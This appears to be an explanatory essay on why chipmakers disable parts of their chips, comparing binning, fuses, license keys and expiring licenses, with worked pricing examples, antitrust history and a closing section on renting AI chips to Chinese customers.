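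*Cost Drivers of Versioning* defines an information good as one whose variable cost does not depend on its quality. A chip with a working block switched off fits that definition as well as software does. The paper advises a firm with one version to consider adding a lower-quality one when its variable costs fall, but not when they rise. It also says that buyers' costs of using an information good affect the choice of versions in the same way as the seller's marginal cost. For a data-center chip, those costs would include electricity.

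Earlier, Bhargava and Choudhary's *Information Goods and Vertical Differentiation* (2001) found that a firm should sell only its best version if that version offers the most benefit for its cost, as it always does when the damaged version costs the same to make. But the paper assumed that each buyer's valuation rises in proportion to quality. Damage then lowers every buyer's valuation by the same percentage, which is the case that fails McAfee's test.

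### An airline tries it

A seller can run an experiment to find out whether its buyers differ in the right way. *Second-degree Price Discrimination*, by Ghili, Sudhir, Jain and Garg, reports one on about 71,400 bookings at an Asian airline, which wanted to know whether passengers should pay less for choosing a seat early. The two versions were choosing a seat more than three days before departure and choosing one later. Passengers generally preferred to choose later. One group saw the normal price for both options. Two groups got a discount on early selection only, 30 percent for one group and 60 percent for the other, and another two got the same discounts on both options.

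Discounting both options brings in people who wouldn't pay the normal price. If these newcomers pick the inferior version more often than existing customers do, then people willing to pay less also care less about the difference between versions, and charging extra for the better one can be profitable. The airline's newcomers did not pick the inferior version more often. A 60 percent discount raised the share of passengers who paid to choose a seat from 5.6 to 8.1 percent, but about 18 percent of those who paid chose early with or without the discount.

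The researchers' model of demand confirmed that timing was a poor way to separate passengers. With the normal price set at 100, the best pair of prices was 151.9 for early selection and 155.0 for late, and the best single price was 154. Charging two prices instead of one would have raised revenue by about 0.005 percent. Passengers differed considerably in what they would pay for a seat, but that had little to do with when they wanted to choose it. The airline raised its price by about half and did not introduce an early discount.

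The same paper simulates a market where the separation works. Moving from one price of 74 to prices of 64.7 and 78 increases profit by 4 percent and total welfare by 0.9 percent, but reduces consumer welfare by 6.3 percent. As in the worked example, the full version becomes more expensive and buyers as a group lose. The researchers regard 4 percent as a substantial gain for this kind of pricing and know of no study that found a much larger one.

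### Which chip features separate buyers

Applying the test to chips takes some guesswork because outsiders do not know what each customer would pay. Suppose a small firm runs a modest AI model on one chip and values that chip at $10,000. A laboratory trains large models on thousands of chips and values each chip at $30,000. A chip costs $4,000 to make. The vendor could disable a tenth of the processor blocks or slow the interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data.

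| | Small firm | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the full chip | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Value with a tenth of the blocks off | $9,000 | $27,000 |
| Value with a slow interconnect | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| McAfee's ratio, blocks off | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| McAfee's ratio, slow interconnect | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Turning off blocks slows almost any demanding job by a similar proportion, so it mostly scales down the chip's value. Once production cost is included, the ratio rises with willingness to pay, so the restriction fails the test. If the vendor sells the chip with fewer blocks for $9,000, the laboratory can get $27,000 of value for that money, so it won't pay more than $12,000 for the full chip.

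Slowing the interconnect comes close to McAfee's ideal. The small firm uses one chip and loses nothing, while the laboratory's chips would spend much of their time waiting, because they have to exchange results constantly during training. If the slow version sells for $10,000, the laboratory would still pay up to $28,000 for the full one. The difference is probably smaller in practice, since companies that run large models for customers also spread them over several chips and would be held back by slow links too.

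The case for restricting the interconnect is stronger when each customer buys many chips. McAfee assumes that each buyer wants at most one unit, and notes that the assumption matters. A laboratory that buys thousands of chips can make up for disabled blocks by buying more of the cheaper version, though the extra chips take up space and use power. It can't easily make up for slow links that way, because with more chips there is more data to exchange over those links.

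Memory also separates buyers, because a model that fits in a chip's memory runs normally, while one that doesn't must be split across chips or moved in and out of slower storage. Someone who runs only small models can lose half the memory without noticing. *Second-degree Price Discrimination* gives a hypothetical smartphone example: if wealthier customers care especially about memory, a maker may gain from selling a low-memory phone even when the extra memory costs nothing. Extra memory on an AI chip is expensive, however, so a vendor would normally leave it off the cheaper product instead of disabling it, and the result would not be a damaged good.

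Which buyers are affected by a limit on numerical precision depends on the number format the vendor restricts. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, whereas AI models mostly run on 16-bit or shorter ones. Disabling 64-bit arithmetic therefore hurts a weather-forecasting center but hardly affects an AI company. That was a sensible way to separate buyers when scientific users would pay the most. If AI companies now pay more, the vendor would have to slow down the shorter formats instead. It could then sell cheaply to gamers while charging AI companies more, as long as games made little use of those formats.

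Customers who use a product heavily are not always willing to pay more for it, either. Ghili and his colleagues cite research on news subscriptions in which the people willing to pay most read the fewest articles, so a limit on reading would mainly have affected those willing to pay less. Likewise, a university group might keep its chips running all year and still have less to spend than a bank that uses them for an hour a day. A chipmaker could test for this with the airline's experiment, taking the same amount off both versions for a random set of customers and checking whether the additional sales go disproportionately to the restricted chip.

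## Why build one chip instead of several?

A chipmaker that wants a cheaper product can design a smaller chip or switch off part of a larger one. Switching off part of a chip wastes some silicon on every unit, while designing a new one has a large one-time cost. Which option is cheaper depends mainly on how many units the firm expects to sell.

### The cost of a second design

The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that developing a fairly large chip for the 2-nanometre process, one of the most advanced in production, costs $725 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, this includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (checking the design for mistakes). An established chipmaker probably spends less. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* notes that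 the estimate is for a company with no existing designs to reuse, and SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* argues that other widely quoted design costs are far too high.

Each design also needs its own set of masks, the stencils a factory uses to print a circuit onto the wafer. SemiAnalysis adds that mask sets are rising in price much faster than wafers, so a design now has to sell in larger volumes to be worth making.

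A cut-down version of an existing chip would cost much less than $725 million, because most of the software and many of the circuits carry over. It would still need its own layout, verification and masks. If this costs F dollars, and the firm expects to sell N of the cheaper chips, a second design saves money when

N × a × w > F,

where a is the idle area on each chip in square millimetres and w is what a square millimetre of silicon costs.

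TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) reports a price of $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer. A wafer holds about 586 chips of 105 square millimetres each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*, so w is about 50 cents per square millimetre. The table uses this price with two illustrative design costs. The lower assumes the firm reuses nearly everything, and the higher is roughly the IBS figure without the software.

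| Idle area per chip | Cost of idle area | Sales needed to recover $100 million | Sales needed to recover $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm² | $12.50 | 8 million | 32 million |
| 100 mm² | $50 | 2 million | 8 million |
| 300 mm² | $150 | 670,000 | 2.7 million |

In each of these cases, a firm that expects to sell half a million of the cheaper chips should not design a separate chip for them. The 22 idle processor blocks on an RTX 5090 take up less than 86 square millimetres, which is less than $43 of silicon at this price. The card sold for $1,999. Intel's 486SX was a mass-market product, which helps explain why Intel eventually designed a separate die for it.

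The table leaves out one advantage of a second, smaller design: a smaller die is less likely to contain a flaw, so a larger share of the chips on each wafer work. But a second design also takes up engineers, and SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon* reports that a shortage of them, along with tighter schedules and more complex chips, has made design a bottleneck for the industry. According to the same article, AMD's MI455X AI accelerator combines 12 logic dies in one package. A maker that builds its products this way could, in principle, offer a cheaper version with fewer dies and leave no silicon idle.

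The calculation also leaves out demand, because it assumes that the firm wants to sell two versions. *Emergence of product differentiation from consumer heterogeneity and asymmetric information* (2008) models a vendor choosing both how many versions to offer and how to make them. It finds that when each version is expensive to set up, making a single version and damaging some of the units can be most profitable.

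### Faulty chips and good ones

Binning gives the firm a supply of lesser chips whether it wants them or not. Economists call this joint production. Just as a farmer who raises sheep for wool also gets mutton, a factory that makes flawless chips also gets some with a faulty block.

This affects whether selling damaged goods is profitable. In the earlier example, with 60 high buyers and 40 low ones, a reduced version was not worth selling if each chip cost $20 to make, because the firm would have lost more on discounts to high buyers than it gained in profit on low ones. Now suppose that a third of dies have a fault in the part that the reduced version doesn't use. To get 60 flawless dies, the firm has to make 90, at a total cost of $1,800.

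| | Revenue | Cost of dies | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 full chips at $100, faulty dies thrown away | $6,000 | $1,800 | $4,200 |
| 60 full chips at $90, 30 faulty ones at $30 | $6,300 | $1,800 | $4,500 |
| 60 full chips at $90, 40 reduced ones at $30 | $6,600 | $2,000 | $4,600 |

Selling the 30 faulty dies is worth it because the firm has already paid for them. That leaves ten low buyers without a chip. The high buyers already have their discount, so serving these ten costs only $20 each and brings in $30 each. About seven of the ten extra dies will be flawless, and the firm will disable part of each. If its factory had made no faulty dies, the firm would not have disabled any flawless ones.

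The share of reduced chips with dormant capacity also changes as the factory improves. Suppose 60 of every 100 customers want the reduced version. If 30 of every 100 dies are faulty, the firm disables some capacity on 30 good ones, and half of the reduced chips contain dormant capacity. Once only 10 in 100 are faulty, it has to do this to 50 good ones, and the share rises to five-sixths, though the product's name, specification and price may not change.

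An outsider would need to know both the fault rate and the sales of each version to work out this proportion, and chipmakers have little reason to publish either. Even prices can be hard to find. Intel does not release the actual prices of individual chips, so Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) could not tell whether it had changed how it priced older processors or had only begun posting prices that had less to do with what customers paid.

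A product's design can hint at why some of its capacity is switched off. NVIDIA's professional card uses 188 of the 192 processor blocks on its die, although its buyers pay for the best version. The most likely reason is that too few dies have all 192 blocks working, and leaving four unused lets NVIDIA use many more dies. The gaming card's 22 unused blocks could serve the same purpose, differentiate the two products, or do both.

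### A fuse or a key

A vendor can disable part of a chip cheaply and permanently by burning a fuse. Using a license instead costs more to run, but it lets the vendor sell the disabled part to a customer who later finds it would be useful.

In *Sequential Screening*, Courty and Li (1998) analyze sellers whose customers learn what they want over time. In their example, leisure travelers value a plane ticket at $600 for certain. Business travelers have a 50% chance of needing to travel, and value the ticket at $1,000 if they do and at nothing if they don't. An airline that sells tickets only after everyone knows their plans earns the most by charging $600. It can earn more by selling two types of ticket in advance, a $600 ticket with no refund for leisure travelers and a $1,000 ticket with a full refund for business travelers. Courty and Li say this raises profit per traveler from almost $600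 to almost $800, which is right if half of the people who end up flying are on business. But the example states that half of the potential customers are business travelers, and in that case revenue per potential customer rises from $450 to $550.

Paying $1,000 for a chip and getting $400 back if a feature stays off is the same as paying $600 and then $400 to turn it on, so Courty and Li's solution for refunds also applies to upgrades. In their solution, customers who are more likely to value the product highly get a refund equal to the cost of supplying it. Turning on a block that is already on the die costs almost nothing, so these customers would get almost no refund and should buy the full version at the start. Everyone else should get a cheaper chip and the option of a fairly expensive upgrade.

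Suppose half of a vendor's customers are likely to need an accelerator and half are not. Likely users have an 80 percent chance of finding it worth $1,000 and a 20 percent chance of finding it worth $200. For unlikely users, the chances are reversed. The accelerator is therefore worth an average of $840 to a likely user and $360 to an unlikely one.

| How the vendor sells the accelerator | Revenue per customer |
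|---|---|
| To everyone at the start, for $360 | $360 |
| To likely users at the start, for $840 | $420 |
| By key only, after customers know, for $1,000 | $500 |
| At the start for $840, or later by key for $1,000 | $520 |

With a fuse, the vendor can use only the first two methods and can earn at most $420. A key raises that maximum to $520, because one in five of the unlikely users turns out to need the accelerator and pays $1,000 for it.

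This gain depends on customers having different chances of needing the feature. If everyone had a 50 percent chance, the accelerator would be worth $600 to each of them on average. Selling it to all of them at the start would bring in $600 per customer, and selling keys later only $500. Intel's argument for On Demand, that buyers don't know at first what they will use, is therefore not enough to make licensing profitable. (The calculation assumes that customers will pay the full average value of something they may not need. Cautious ones would pay less, which favors the key.)

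The vendor must also keep the key expensive. If likely users expected its price to fall to $600, waiting would give them an 80 percent chance of gaining $400, or $320 on average, so they would pay no more than $520 at the start. This might explain why Intel charged so much more for the 487SX than it needed to charge to protect sales of the 486DX. Customers who already knew they needed a coprocessor would buy the 486DX, and those who found out later would pay extra.

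Keys also reduce the stock a vendor has to hold. Suppose weekly orders for each of two versions average 100, with a standard deviation of 30, and vary independently. A vendor that keeps two standard deviations in reserve needs 60 spare chips of each version, or 120 in total. If one chip can become either version, the vendor needs only about 85 spares, because high orders for one version are often offset by low orders for the other. A vendor that uses fuses can get some of this reduction by burning them as late as possible, but not once the chips have left for a distributor.

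However, the vendor has to run an activation service for as long as customers might want to buy keys, and help them when a key doesn't work. Someone may also find a way around the lock, and a flaw in how the chip checks keys could make it possible to unlock every chip of that model. The vendor would then lose later sales of keys, as well as revenue from customers who would have paid $840 at the start but could instead buy the cheap version and unlock it themselves.

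A less obvious cost is that licensing doesn't mix well with binning. A customer who buys a key expects the feature to work, so the vendor has to test every locked block and can't use dies in which that block is faulty. Intel apparently did not even test the coprocessors in its early 486SX chips. If it had sold keys to them, it would have needed to. (A license can also expire, which gives the vendor something to sell again but requires a different argument.)

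### What Intel earned from its product line

The best evidence that processor makers profit from how they space their versions comes from Chris Nosko's 2011 Harvard thesis, which Pakes summarizes in *Lessons From Empirical Work on Market Dynamics*. The thesis covers the Core 2 Duo, a much faster and more efficient generation of desktop processors that Intel launched in July 2006. In June, the month before the launch, Intel and AMD were competing hard for buyers of fast chips. The most expensive chip was AMD's, at just over $1,000, and seven others sold for between $600 and $1,000. By October, no chips sold in that price range.

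Nosko found that Intel's return on the new generation came mainly from removing mid-priced chips. Someone who might have bought an $800 chip now had to choose between the most expensive chip and a much slower one. As in the two-version examples, the worse alternative let the seller charge more for the best product. The mid-priced Panasonic microwave was the kind of compromise option that Intel removed.

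AMD's retreat made this possible. Pakes (2015), in *Product Repositioning and Short-Run Responses to Environmental Change*, notes that AMD was no longer selling high-priced chips by October. If AMD had still offered a good chip for $800, Intel could not have kept customers from buying it. Nosko also estimated that if the two companies merged, the middle of the range would probably empty out in much the same way. A merger would not make any chip faster, so this result suggests that the lack of competition, and not just the new technology, emptied the middle.

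The thesis also helps explain how Intel rearranged its products in a few months. According to Pakes, a processor maker can easily sell chips that perform worse than the best of the current generation. The performance available at a given price changed about as often as the price of a given level of performance. This evidence shows that a firm with a strong lead can make money by controlling the gaps between its products. It doesn't show how much of the difference between Intel's versions came from disabled circuitry, since a slower chip can also be a different die or one that failed a speed test.

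Adding versions costs money, even when they share a design. In *Upstream Innovation and Product Variety in the U.S. Home PC Market*, Eizenberg (2014) estimated that PC buyers differed greatly in what they wanted, but that fixed costs took up a substantial part of the profit on each machine. He asked whether PC makers dropped basic models too quickly when Intel released better processors. According to Pakes's summary, keeping those models would have helped poorer consumers without raising total welfare.

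Intel's strength in these markets had several sources, so it is hard to say how much Intel earned from segmentation alone. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* reports that Intel and AMD sold 95 percent of PC processors, and estimates that without AMD, higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year. Intel also used contracts to keep customers from buying AMD's chips. Grigolon and Sovinsky (2026) measured these restrictions from litigation records and modeled how an exclusive deal with one PC maker can make others less willing to adopt AMD's chips, because lost sales weaken AMD as a future supplier.

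### The test of Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand met most of the theory's conditions. The features were specialized, so many customers would hardly miss them, and a customer could buy a key after learning whether its software would benefit. Besides the accelerators for compression and moving data, Tom's Hardware lists one for analyzing databases held in memory, a unit that spreads work across processor cores, and a system for protecting sensitive data in memory. TechSpot also lists a feature for managing groups of storage drives, available only on fifth-generation Xeon processors.

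The scheme nevertheless seems to have ended about four years after Intel first presented the idea. Tom's Hardware doubts that it ever became popular, and TechSpot wonders which customers had supposedly asked for it. Neither names a company that considered the keys and rejected them, so the reasons have to be inferred from people's complaints and the economics.

The main complaint was that customers would be paying twice for hardware they already owned. An RTX 5090 buyer could make the same complaint about the chip's 22 disabled blocks, but doesn't know whether any of them work. When a vendor sells a key, the buyer knows the locked circuitry works, because the key would otherwise be useless. Licensing therefore exposes the vendor to a complaint that binning usually avoids, even when the customer pays no more in total.

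Only Intel could sell keys to its own chips, but competition probably limited the price of the keys as well. AMD was selling server processors to the same customers and could compete without offering identical accelerators. Customers could also do the same work on ordinary processor cores. If an accelerator did the work of four cores, for example, and extra cores cost $100 each on either company's processors, no customer would pay more than $400 for the key. Most would pay less, because someone has to adapt the software to use the accelerator.

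The locks may also have made the accelerators less valuable. Software has to be written or adjusted to use an accelerator, and developers have less reason to do this if few machines have it turned on. With little software available, fewer customers would buy keys, which would discourage developers further. The 486SX had less of this problem because spreadsheet and design programs could already use a coprocessor. Intel could have avoided the problem by turning the accelerators on for everyone and recovering their cost in the price of the processor. This is also the best choice in Courty and Li's model when customers are all equally unsure of what they need.

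## Why would a seller want hardware licenses that expire?

A license that expires turns part of a sale into a rental. The buyer owns the chip but has to pay again, after a year or a set number of hours, to keep using whatever the license unlocks. This mainly helps the vendor convince buyers that the price won't fall later. The repeat payments don't by themselves earn the vendor more, because a buyer who expects them will pay less at the start.

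### Competing with past sales

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1972 that a monopolist has trouble keeping its price up if its goods last a long time. In *The Leasing Monopolist*, Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1990) divide customers into the Highs, who are willing to pay a high price, and the Lows, who are not. The Highs wait because they expect the seller to cut the price later to sell to the Lows. Coase argued that if the goods never wear out, customers will expect the price to drop quickly to marginal cost and will refuse to pay more even at the start. This is the Coase conjecture, and it implies that a monopolist can lose all its monopoly profit just because its product is durable.

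Leasing solves the problem because a customer who leases is still in the market next year, so a lower rent for the Lows means a lower rent for the Highs too. Waldman (2004), in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*, explains this in terms of ownership. A firm that leases its goods still owns them, so unlike a firm that has sold them, it loses money when their value falls. It takes that loss into account before it puts more of them on the market.

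*Durable-Goods Monopolists* (Bulow 1982) reduces the argument to two periods. Suppose a chip lasts two years and costs nothing to make, and everyone values money next year as much as money this year. If a share q of all possible users have a chip, a year's use sells for p = 1 − q.

A firm that rents out its chips earns q(1 − q) a year. This is largest when q is 0.5, which brings in 0.25 a year, or 0.50 over the two years. The firm doesn't put more chips on the market in the second year because that would lower the rent on all of them.

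For a firm that sells, the calculation starts with the second year. If it has already sold q₁ chips and now sells q₂ more, a year's use is worth 1 − q₁ − q₂. The firm earns q₂(1 − q₁ − q₂), which is largest when

q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2.

The second-year price is then also (1 − q₁)/2. Buyers in the first year will pay for that year's use, 1 − q₁, plus what the chip will be worth a year later:

p₁ = (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₁)/2 = 3(1 − q₁)/2.

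Over both years the firm earns

3q₁(1 − q₁)/2 + (1 − q₁)²/4.

This stops rising when 1 − 2.5q₁ = 0, so the firm sells 0.4 in the first year.

| | Renting | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in use, year one | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Chips in use, year two | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Price | 0.50 each year | 0.90, then 0.30 |
| Revenue | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.250 | 0.325 |

The selling firm could also earn 0.50 if buyers trusted it to sell half a unit at a price of 1 and then stop. But it could then sell another 0.25 units at a price of 0.25. Buyers who expected this would pay only 0.75 at the start, and the firm would earn 0.4375 in total. Without buyers' trust, its best option is to sell 0.4 units at the start, which earns it 0.45 overall. Renting earns the firm 0.05 more than this and leaves buyers 0.075 worse off.

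Waldman doubts that many firms have this problem, because a seller can often commit to future prices by contract or earn a reputation for not cutting them. A contract might promise early buyers a refund if the price drops, for example. The problem also shrinks if goods wear out or if each extra unit costs more to make than the last, and a chipmaker that can't get enough wafers has little reason to cut prices quickly. Waldman thinks new products are a more serious problem, because it is much harder to write a contract about them. A chipmaker can hardly promise not to design a better chip. Customers who expect a better chip will pay less for the current one, unless they can lease it so that the chipmaker bears the loss in value.

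### Damage, leasing and keys

A firm that can't lease may be able to use Hahn's method instead and sell low buyers a damaged version at the start. An illustrative market with 60 high buyers and 40 low ones shows how the two methods compare. Each chip lasts two years and costs $35 to make. The full version is worth $100 a year to a high buyer and $50 to a low one, while the damaged version is worth $40 a year to a high buyer and $20 to a low one. Both groups lose 60% of the value, so the damaged version fails McAfee's test.

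If the firm sells only the full version, high buyers know that the price will fall to $50 in the second year. They would gain $50 by waiting, so they will pay at most $150 for two years of use worth $200. If the firm also sells the damaged version for $40 at the start, high buyers could gain $40 by choosing it, so they will pay up to $160 for the full version.

| | Sell full version only | Sell both versions | Lease full version only |
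|---|---|---|---|
| Price to high buyers | $150 | $160 | $100 a year |
| What low buyers get | Full version in year two, for $50 | Damaged version at once, for $40 | Nothing |
| Profit | $7,500 | $7,700 | $9,900 |
| Gain to each high buyer | $50 | $40 | $0 |
| Profit plus buyers' gains | $10,500 | $10,100 | $9,900 |

In this example, damaging chips raises profit by only $200, while leasing raises it by $2,400. Leasing is also the worst of the three options for everyone combined, because the 40 low-value buyers never get a chip.

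The damaged version helps the firm only because replacing it later isn't worthwhile. In the second year, a low buyer would pay $30 more for the full version, but a new chip costs $35. If chips cost $20, the firm would sell the replacements, buyers would expect it to, and damaging chips would no longer help the firm. Hahn associates expensive replacement with hardware and cheap replacement with software. A license-gated feature is like software in this respect, because issuing a key costs almost nothing.

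Making the key expire removes this difficulty. Suppose all 100 buyers have the reduced version, and a key adds $60 of value a year for the 60 high buyers and $30 for the 40 low ones. If the high buyers buy permanent keys in the first year, the vendor can sell keys to the low buyers for $30 in the second and collect $1,200. High buyers who foresee this will wait for the lower price. If keys last only a year, the high buyers need new ones in the second year. Charging $60 that year brings in $3,600, while charging everyone $30 brings in $3,000, so the vendor keeps the price at $60 and nobody gains by waiting.

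### Old chips

A used chip competes with a new one much as a reduced version competes with a full one. Waldman describes how the price of used goods limits what a seller can charge for new ones, which gives a monopolist a reason to make its goods wear out too soon. An expiring license could have the same effect without changing the chip, since the vendor could refuse to renew it after a few years or charge the second owner for a new license.

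Whether a vendor benefits from licenses that expire depends on its customers. In an illustrative case, a laboratory values two years' use of a new chip at $30,000 and two years' use of a two-year-old chip at $18,000. Universities will pay $10,000 for a two-year-old chip. The laboratory could buy an old chip at that price and come out $8,000 ahead, so it will pay at most $22,000, net of resale, for two years with a new one. Because it can resell the new chip for $10,000, it will pay the vendor up to $32,000. If the license expired after two years, the laboratory could neither buy an old chip nor resell its own, and it would pay up to $30,000. In this case, the vendor can charge the laboratory $2,000 more per chip when there is a second-hand market.

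If the laboratory valued an old chip at $22,000 instead, it would pay only $28,000 for a new one, and the vendor would gain from making old chips useless. Anderson and Ginsburgh (1991), in *Price discrimination via second-hand markets*, likewise found that a monopolist may gain or lose from resale, and that one able to control the quality of its used goods might want them worthless or as good as new.

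Leasing has another advantage when buyers can't judge the quality of a used product, because owners of the best ones tend to keep them. *The Role of Leasing Under Adverse Selection* (Hendel and Lizzeri, 2002) models a car lease as setting both the rent and the price at which the customer may keep the car when the lease ends. A firm that sells cars outright can't control that second price. The paper finds that a producer with market power gains from setting it and from dividing its customers into groups. An expiring license gives a chipmaker only some of this advantage. The chipmaker controls whether an old chip runs, but the chip stays with its owner, so the next buyer still doesn't know how hard it has been used.

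### Charging by use

A license can also run out after a certain amount of use, as with the metered version of Intel On Demand. This lets a vendor charge heavy users more without knowing in advance who they are. Suppose an hour on a chip is worth $2 to every customer. Ten customers need 1,000 hours a year, ten others need 6,000, and each chip costs the vendor $1,000 a year.

| How the vendor charges | Customers served | Yearly profit |
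|---|---|---|
| $2,000 a year | 20 | $20,000 |
| $12,000 a year | 10 | $110,000 |
| $2 an hour | 20 | $120,000 |

The example makes metering look better than it is because it assumes every hour is equally valuable. In practice, customers will skip any job worth less than the hourly fee, even though the chip is idle and running the job would cost the vendor nothing. Metering also works poorly when the heaviest users have the least money.

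A firm can charge for use without a meter if the product consumes supplies. IBM's tabulating machines of the 1950s ran on punched cards, and customers who did more work needed more cards. As long as customers had to buy their cards from IBM, a profit on each card would have worked like a charge for use.

### Why buyers resist

A customer who buys an expiring license has to worry about how much the vendor will charge to renew it once the customer depends on it. Suppose a feature is worth $1,000 a year for two years, but the customer must first spend $600 adapting its software to use it. If the license costs $600 a year, the customer comes out $200 ahead. But by the second year the customer has already spent the money on software, so it will pay up to $1,000 to renew. If the vendor charges that much, the customer loses $200 overall.

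A customer who expects the vendor to raise the price at renewal won't buy the first license, and the vendor loses the sale. The risk of an increase is greater if the vendor can quote each customer a separate price, because a customer who renews at a high price reveals that the feature is worth at least that much to them. To reassure customers, the vendor could fix the renewal price in advance or offer a permanent key as well.

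Competition protects customers better than promises do, but it also makes leasing less attractive to the vendor. Wiley and colleagues explain that a firm that leases out its machines will hesitate to start a price war, because lower prices reduce the value of the machines it still owns. Potential rivals know that a firm that has sold its machines can cut prices more freely, so a monopolist that wants to deter them may do better by selling.

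### What the courts did and did not forbid

American courts have twice made a dominant firm sell machines that it preferred to lease. United Shoe Machinery had more than 75 percent of the market for shoe machinery and offered 178 of its 342 machine types only on lease. Its ten-year leases required factories to use each machine to full capacity, and United enforced this requirement when a factory gave the work to a competitor's machine.

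In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corporation* (1953), the federal court in Massachusetts ordered the company to offer for sale any type of machine it leased, on terms that did not make leasing substantially more attractive. The court also banned the full-capacity clause, limited leases to five years, and gave lessees the right to return a machine after one year. The company could still lease its machines, and it could charge by the unit if it set no minimum.

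Wiley and colleagues think the court was wrong that leasing kept competitors out. A customer with a short lease can switch to a rival more easily than one that has bought a machine, and they argue that long leases exclude rivals no more than sales do. They see a better reason for the ban in Coase's later argument that a monopolist that has to sell may be unable to keep its price high. But they would still drop the ban, because Coase's argument applies only under strict conditions that courts would find costly to check.

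IBM settled a similar case without a trial and without admitting anything. Under *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), it had to offer its machines for sale on terms comparable to its leases. For ten years, it also had to let customers with leases longer than a year cancel after the first year. IBM could no longer require customers to buy its cards, so it could not use card sales to meter their use of the machines. It also could not require them to disclose what they used a standard machine for. Most customers kept renting, according to Wiley and colleagues, so fear of the vendor evidently did not outweigh the convenience. By the 1990s IBM faced strong competition, and in *United States v. International Business Machines Corp*, Griesa (1997) approved phasing out the last restrictions by July 2001.

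Each decree bound only the company it named. In 1968 the Supreme Court read the United Shoe decision as a rule against monopolists that only lease, but two appeals courts later allowed lease-only policies in other cases. These precedents pose little risk to a chipmaker without monopoly power. A monopolist could reduce its legal risk by also selling a permanent key at a comparable price, although that would give up some of the benefit of expiry.

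A seller can also attach restrictions to a sale, but it can't enforce them through patent law. The printer company Lexmark sold toner cartridges at full price, or at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. When another company refilled and resold used cartridges, Lexmark sued it for patent infringement. Chief Justice Roberts (2017) rejected the claim in his opinion in *Impression Products v. Lexmark International*, holding that a sale, in the United States or abroad, exhausts the seller's patent rights in the item, whatever restrictions the seller attaches. According to Justia's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc* (2017), a seller may still be able to enforce such a restriction as a contract. But a contract normally binds only the people who made it, and the refiller had not agreed to Lexmark's restrictions.

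The ruling does not prevent a seller from building a lock into a product or require it to provide a key. It also does not cover genuine leases, which the Supreme Court had distinguished from sales in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Company* (1918). Firmware is a separate matter because copyright also protects it. The ruling arguably makes technical locks more attractive to sellers, because a chip that stops working without a valid license restricts every later owner, including those the vendor could not sue.

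### Renting AI chips to China

Cloud companies already rent out AI chips, and they can cut off a customer without a lock on the chips because they keep the chips themselves. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China but had not restricted renting them as of May 2026, so Chinese companies could legally rent them even in American data centers. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, or about $80,000 per chip.

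RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), by the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, makes the case for renting as US policy. It was published days after President Trump announced that NVIDIA would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling the H20, a chip made for China. Egan and Heim argue that once the United States sells a chip, it has no control over who uses it or for what, whereas a cloud company can check its customers for military connections and end their access at any stage. They also see each renewal as a chance to negotiate, while customers who own their chips replace them only every three or four years. They add that renting brings in revenue for both the chipmaker and the cloud company.

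The argument about control is stronger than the one about revenue. The Chinese customer pays a single rent, which has to cover both the chip and the cloud company's services. America gains the revenue from those services only if the cloud company is American, and Tencent's provider is not. The argument about renewals also depends on short contracts, but Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, longer than the three or four years that Egan and Heim give for replacing chips. A government could still order a cloud company to cut off a customer mid-contract, but it would need the legal authority to do so.

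Some critics object to renting because it gives China the computing power that export controls are meant to deny it. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government treat remote access as an export. Tan advises caution because the government can restrict remote access only once, and doing so early might push China to replace American chips sooner. Tan adds that renting may also let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, and that 2,300 chips are enough to adjust an advanced model but far too few to train a new one.

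Other critics would rather sell the chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that withholding chips will lead China to develop better ones of its own. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) replies that sales are unlikely to create lasting dependence either. After Trump decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200, Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested selling limited numbers and using each shipment as leverage, which would recover part of what Egan and Heim hoped to get from renewals. This leverage works only if China is willing to buy. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported that by June 2026 American regulators had approved some sales, but the Chinese authorities had not let their companies buy.

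Renting is also harder to supervise than the proposal suggests. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run. Tan points out that a customer can hide behind a shell company or divide a large training job among several data centers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how much computing power accumulates and how people use it over time. That takes continuous work, and Tan expects cloud companies to do most of it.

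An expiring license on the chip adds little for customers who will accept a cloud service, because the operator can already cut off their access without having to protect the chip from tampering by an owner with a laboratory. The license would matter more for customers who insist on keeping the chips in their own buildings, where it could make a sale abroad almost as revocable as a rental. But it would not show who is using the chips. A data center in Indonesia could hold a valid license for every chip and still rent them to INF Tech, so the vendor or regulator issuing the licenses would have to require the data center to check its customers as a condition of renewal.

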